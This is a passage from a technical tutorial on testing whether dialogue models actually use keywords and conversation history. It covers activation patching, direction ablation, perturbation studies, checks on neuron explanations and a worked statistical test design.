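Other edits test narrower questions. Shuffling a list of keywords shows whether the generator uses their order, which a word cloud doesn't display. Deleting a keyword shows whether the reply depends on it, but the reply may also change because the list is shorter. Replacing the keyword with another of the same kind avoids this problem.

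### Editing the context vector

Editing the printed output of a keyword head has no effect on the reply, because the generator never receives those words. The researcher has to edit the information in the context vector φ from which the head predicts them. The head's score for a word v is W_v · φ + b_v. Let u be the direction of W_v, scaled to length 1. The researcher can remove whatever the vector contains along this direction:

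φ′ = φ − (u · φ) u

The score for "hotel" is then b_v in every conversation, so the score no longer reflects what the user said. Another option is to shift the vector by adding a multiple of u. A third is activation patching, which copies the value along u from one conversation, A, into another, B:

φ_B′ = φ_B + (u · φ_A − u · φ_B) u

If the user asks for a hotel in conversation A and a guesthouse in the otherwise identical conversation B, a model that uses this direction should reply to B as if the user had asked for a hotel. Model C's reply would stay the same, because the generator in this toy model ignores the keyword information.

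In Dey and Desarkar's model, the context vector comes from the final layer and directly determines only the first token of the reply, so editing it could miss most of the effect. Developers should also edit an earlier layer, whose states the model can use to generate later tokens. They would need a new direction for that layer, such as the average difference between its states in hotel and guesthouse conversations.

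If removing a keyword's direction doesn't change the reply, the model may still use the information. After "hotel" is removed, for example, the directions for "room" and "parking" probably still indicate that the user wants a hotel. Developers can check by training a new classifier on the edited vectors. If it still recognises hotel conversations, the edit left too much of the information in place to test whether the model uses it.

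### Editing the conversation

Researchers can also delete or replace words in the conversation itself, which requires no access to the model's internal state. This tests whether the model uses the user's words, but not whether those words affect the reply through the keywords. If replacing "cheap" with "expensive" changes both the keywords and the reply, the conversation may still have affected the reply without going through the keywords.

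The best-known early study of this kind is *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* by Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019). They trained two kinds of recurrent network and a small transformer on four dialogue datasets, then damaged the conversation history in ten ways at test time. Five of the edits applied to whole turns, such as reversing their order or keeping only the last one, and five applied to the words within each turn, such as shuffling them or deleting all the nouns.

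The researchers measured the model's perplexity on the human reply. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, and it should rise if damage to the history removes information the model needs. The table shows some of the increases. In the MutualFriends conversations, two speakers look for a friend they have in common, and the bAbI conversations are artificial restaurant bookings.

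| Dataset | Transformer, normal history | Words shuffled | Nouns deleted | Turns shuffled | Turns shuffled, recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 28.73 | +0.15 | +2.60 | +0.82 | +2.54 |
| Persona-Chat | 40.78 | +0.01 | +0.32 | +1.22 | +6.70 |
| MutualFriends | 10.63 | +0.07 | +1.50 | +1.06 | +1.24 |
| bAbI | 1.07 | +0.00 | +0.37 | +0.38 | +41.21 |

Shuffling the words barely affected the transformer. It affected the recurrent network with attention somewhat more, with increases between 0.25 and 2.82. Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models use far less of the dialogue history than they could, and that transformers may treat it like a bag of words.

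The transformer may still have used keywords, since a model that treats the history as a bag of words may depend heavily on which words it contains. Deleting the nouns tests this more directly, and it had a larger effect than shuffling on every dataset. The raw increases in perplexity are hard to compare across datasets because a rise of 0.37 is about 35% of the normal perplexity on bAbI, while 0.32 is less than 1% on Persona-Chat. An average can also hide the effect of a word such as "wheelchair" that matters in only a few conversations.

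Training can make a model react more to its history. *Learning from Perturbations* (Zhou, Li and Li, 2021) rewarded a model for replies that became less likely when the history was damaged. The reward is the log-probability difference defined above, with the history changed instead of the keywords. After this training, damaging the history raised the model's perplexity by 3.69 on DailyDialog, compared with 2.71 for the ordinary model, and by 2.37 on a corpus of film subtitles, compared with 1.94.

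### Comparable tests on recent chat models

Recent chat models are much larger than Sankar and colleagues' two-layer transformer, and they do react to some changes in the input. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that reordering the input changed the performance of both models it tested, even when this only swapped two choices with the same meaning. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave models the same task either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 scored 30 to 40% lower on average when the task came in pieces.

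Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the models' own earlier replies contribute to this loss. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on six kinds of task. In finished conversations, they replaced every earlier assistant reply with "Acknowledged", kept the users' messages the same, and had the model write its final answer again.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but this average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming. A developer who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the earlier replies hardly mattered.

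The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, 57.6% of the replacements left the final score unchanged, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the model ignored the reply, since two different wrong answers both score zero. In one model, Qwen3-14B, the amount of attention given to a reply also didn't distinguish the replacements that improved the score from those that left it unchanged, so attention weights can't replace this kind of test.

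One of the study's controls would also be useful for keywords. "Acknowledged" is much shorter than most replies, so the researchers also tested a version that repeated it to match the original reply's length. On 264 conversations, the short and long versions raised scores by almost the same amount, 0.069 and 0.068, so length probably doesn't explain the effect.

The second control accounts for chance. A conversation that went badly may go better on a second attempt even without an edit, so the researchers reran 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with and without the replacements. The replacements still raised the score by 0.085 on average. Results varied between runs even at the setting meant to make output repeatable, where only 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

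Real conversations often depend little on their history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on logged chats, with GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved or improved quality, but deleting the whole history lowered it substantially. In the paper's data, 36.4% of user messages could stand alone. So if deleting a cue barely changes the model's reply, the next message may not have needed that cue.

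The models sometimes used history they should have ignored. One user asked for code for UMAP, a method for plotting data, and later wanted t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE, but wrote correct code when its earlier reply was missing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used longer conversations whose questions never became harder. After turn 20, accuracy was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with a checked summary.

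These studies show that recent models can depend strongly on what is in the conversation, which can help or hurt their performance. But they measure success or a judge's preference instead of perplexity, so they don't show how much more sensitive models have become since 2019.

### Testing labels that come from top words

A reader who names a group of large words in a cloud is proposing an explanation of what the model responds to. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested similar explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Bills and others had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL from text that activated them. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

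Their first test was observational. For the explanation "days of the week", they collected sentences that mention such days and sentences that activated the neuron. The neuron responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Across all 300 explanations, the neurons were active for 64% of the text that should have activated them, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that did activate them. Explanations with higher original scores did no better.

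The original scores were high because they came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that it appears in any of the five random passages is about 0.5%, so the mistake would almost never affect the score. A word cloud has the same weakness because it shows the words that occur, not the related words that a reader's label wrongly includes.

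In the second test, the researchers intervened by replacing a neuron's value with its value from a run on a different prompt. For example, the model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers copied in a neuron's value from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should now write 2001. They did this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using progressively larger groups of neurons whose explanations fitted the concept.

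On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers chose because they responded strongly to the relevant words and weakly to others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. Observation can therefore help find the parts a model uses, provided it includes text that should not activate them. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

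Later work on sparse autoencoders supports this distinction. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on activating text fail to capture a feature's effect on the output. Descriptions based on the words a feature makes more likely did better, and combining both kinds worked best. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features closely tied to the input were mostly in early layers, while features with a predictable effect on the output were mostly in later ones.

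A label can also be partly right. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When the researchers amplified a feature labeled as being about tennis, the answer changed to soccer, and the model wrote about tennis only when they doubled the amplification. Testing only the lower strength would have suggested that the label was wrong.

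Developers could draw two clouds for each large keyword from a keyword head. The first would contain the words in conversations where the head predicts the keyword. The second would contain the words that become more likely in the reply when developers amplify the keyword's direction in the context vector.

### Information that bypasses the keywords or hides in them

A generator with access to both the keywords and the conversation may recover a deleted keyword from the conversation. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, show how large this effect can be. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Here the reasoning text corresponds to the keywords, and the original problem corresponds to the conversation.

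When the researchers removed the reasoning and let the models write freely, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems and OLMo-3.1 solved 28%. Both scored 0% when they had to continue immediately after "Thus, the answer is". With the reasoning intact, the two ways of answering gave almost the same scores. Writing freely let the models work out the problem again, which made the original reasoning look less important than it was for an immediate answer.

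Developers can likewise withhold the conversation from the generator during a test. But a generator that has always received both inputs may fail simply because one is missing, so it is often better to give it a keyword that conflicts with the conversation. If the user asks for something cheap and the keyword is "expensive", the reply will show which input the generator follows.

The same experiments show that how often a word appears can have little to do with whether a model uses it. When the models answered immediately, they still solved 62 to 90% of the problems after the researchers shuffled all the words of the reasoning. They solved only 0 to 3% when the researchers replaced the words with random ones drawn according to word frequency. In another test, the researchers inserted a false answer three times as often as the true one, which would have made it larger in a word cloud of that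 text, but accuracy didn't change.

Keywords can also carry information unrelated to their meaning. A model might learn to add "please" whenever the user is angry, and the generator might then use "please" as a signal to apologise. During training, KW-Seq2Seq passes on keywords as weights over the whole vocabulary, so that the reply loss can also train the keyword decoder. If developers don't round these weights to a single word, small differences between them can also carry information that a list of keywords doesn't show.

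To check whether the keywords carry hidden information, developers can convert them to plain text, replace each with a close synonym and feed them back in. If the generator relies on the keywords' meaning, the reply should stay much the same. If replacing "please" with "kindly" removes the apology from the reply, "please" was serving as a code. The reply may also change because a synonym is unfamiliar to the generator, so developers should use words that were common in its training data.

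### Unnatural edits and backup components

A model may react to a deletion because the text has become strange or because all the later words have moved forward, even if the deleted word was unimportant. One remedy is to make edits that leave a natural sentence. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) replaces "breath" with "pause" or "glimpse" in a prompt that begins "Take a deep breath", and also tests removing the word.

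*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppresses a word inside the model instead. A transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token of the prompt and uses them to generate later tokens. The researchers set both to zero for one word, which leaves the prompt and the position of every token unchanged. But the states of later prompt words may already contain information about the suppressed word, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignored it.

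Another remedy is to make equally strange edits to words that should not matter. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) replaced the words that seemed most important for predicting the next word of a Harry Potter text. The models' predictions became much worse, even when the substitutes were the same part of speech. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words did little harm. In a second task, comparing the models with recordings of brain activity, random replacements also did a lot of damage. Without this control, the researchers could have attributed all of the damage in that task to the important words.

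Backup components cause the opposite error. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and others on parts of language models that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another part. If developers remove the "hotel" direction and the reply stays the same, a backup may have supplied the information. In that case, the model did use the direction before the edit, even though it could produce the same reply without it.

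Developers can reduce this risk by replacing a value with a conflicting one instead of removing it, since a backup may start working only when information is missing. They can also edit the keyword and its likely substitutes together. If removing "hotel" or "room" alone has no effect but removing both does, the model needs only one of them.

### When patching a direction misleads

Makelov and colleagues describe a further problem, in which patching a direction changes the output although the model doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrate it with a network that copies a number x to its output through three internal units:

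(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third determines the output. Suppose the researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching only the first unit or only the second leaves the output at 1.

But patching along an equal mixture of the first two units changes the internal state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit. The patch takes the first unit's difference between the two runs and adds part of it to the second unit, which affects the output. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses this mixture to carry x.

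Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers searched for directions that carry the order of the two names and measured how much patching reduced this preference. A reduction of 100% leaves no preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses it.

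| What the researchers patched | Direction inside one layer | Direction in the main stream between layers |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction inside the layer loses most of its effect when the part that later computation can't use is removed. Replacing all the layer's activations even strengthens the right answer slightly. The direction in the main stream passes both checks. The researchers also found an effective direction inside the layer after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

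In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks naturally spread information over several directions, some of which later parts of the network don't use, so a correct explanation may include such directions. They apply the check to the third unit of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer. Removing the unit's disconnected part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so it would also fail the check.

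The objection is sound for that network, but the network is a poor test of the check. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading mixture, which would therefore do better than the third unit. If we first rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, both outputs return to 5. Either way, the check fails to single out the third unit. In GPT-2, however, it clearly separated the two directions.

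Wu and colleagues also note that patching the direction inside the layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They read this as a failure to find any structure, since their own searches often succeed in about 85% of cases. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure the model's preference, because several parts of a model often share a task and one part may matter even if it can't change the answer alone. Both views are reasons to be cautious about a weak effect from one direction.

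Developers who patch a keyword direction should therefore also patch the whole context vector at the same place. If patching the direction changes the reply but patching the whole vector doesn't, the direction is suspect. They should also prefer to patch at places that all the relevant information has to pass through, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

### A test for one large word

Suppose "cheap" is large in the word cloud of a booking assistant with a keyword bottleneck. The developers want to know whether the assistant uses that keyword when it recommends restaurants. They collect 200 restaurant conversations in which the user asks for something cheap and the model predicts "cheap". They include only restaurant conversations so that differences between restaurants and trains don't affect the result.

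For each conversation, they write two replies that differ only in the price, such as "I found several cheap places in the centre" and "I found several expensive places in the centre". The measure is the model's preference for the first:

m = log P(cheap reply) − log P(expensive reply)

They then replace the keyword "cheap" with "expensive", keep the conversation the same and measure m again. As a control, they replace a random keyword that is about as frequent as "cheap" in restaurant conversations. If they pick "centre", they replace it with "north", which may change the area in the reply but shouldn't affect the price. They repeat the test with several control words so that the result depends less on any one of them.

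Suppose the cheap reply is 8 times as likely as the expensive one before any edit, 2 times as likely after the change to "expensive" and 7 times as likely after the control edit. The effect of changing "cheap" is ln 8 − ln 2 = 1.39, and the effect of the control is ln 8 − ln 7 = 0.13. The net effect is the difference, ln 7 − ln 2 = 1.25. If net effects vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for an average over 200 conversations is about ±0.28.

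An average of 1.25 would then be strong evidence that the assistant uses "cheap". A result near zero would not be enough to show that it ignores the word. The developers should decide in advance how small an effect they would ignore, for example 0.2. With the same variation, they would need about 400 conversations to show that the effect is smaller than this. They should also confirm that the test can detect an effect, for example by replacing the whole keyword list. In case the two prepared replies are not typical, they should also let the model write its own replies and compare these with several reruns with the keywords unchanged.

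For a model with a keyword head, the developers would patch the "cheap" direction from a copy of the conversation in which the user asks for something expensive, and patch the "centre" direction as a control. They would need different conversations to test "restaurant", because nearly every restaurant conversation produces that word. In conversations that involve both a restaurant and a hotel, they could swap "restaurant" and "hotel".

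The developers should also change "cheap" to "expensive" in the user's request and let the model predict new keywords. Together, the two edits have four possible outcomes.

| Effect of changing only the keyword | Effect of changing the user's request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | The keyword follows the request, and the reply depends on the keyword |
| Negligible | Clear | The reply depends on the request by another route |
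| Negligible | Negligible | The reply doesn't depend on the requested price |
| Clear | Negligible | The reply depends on the keyword, but the keyword doesn't follow the request |

In the last case, the model may predict "cheap" for everyone because most users in the training data wanted cheap restaurants. The generator would then recommend cheap places even to users who asked for expensive ones. The model would still be using the keyword, even though the keyword reflects how common that preference was in the training data rather than what the user asked for.
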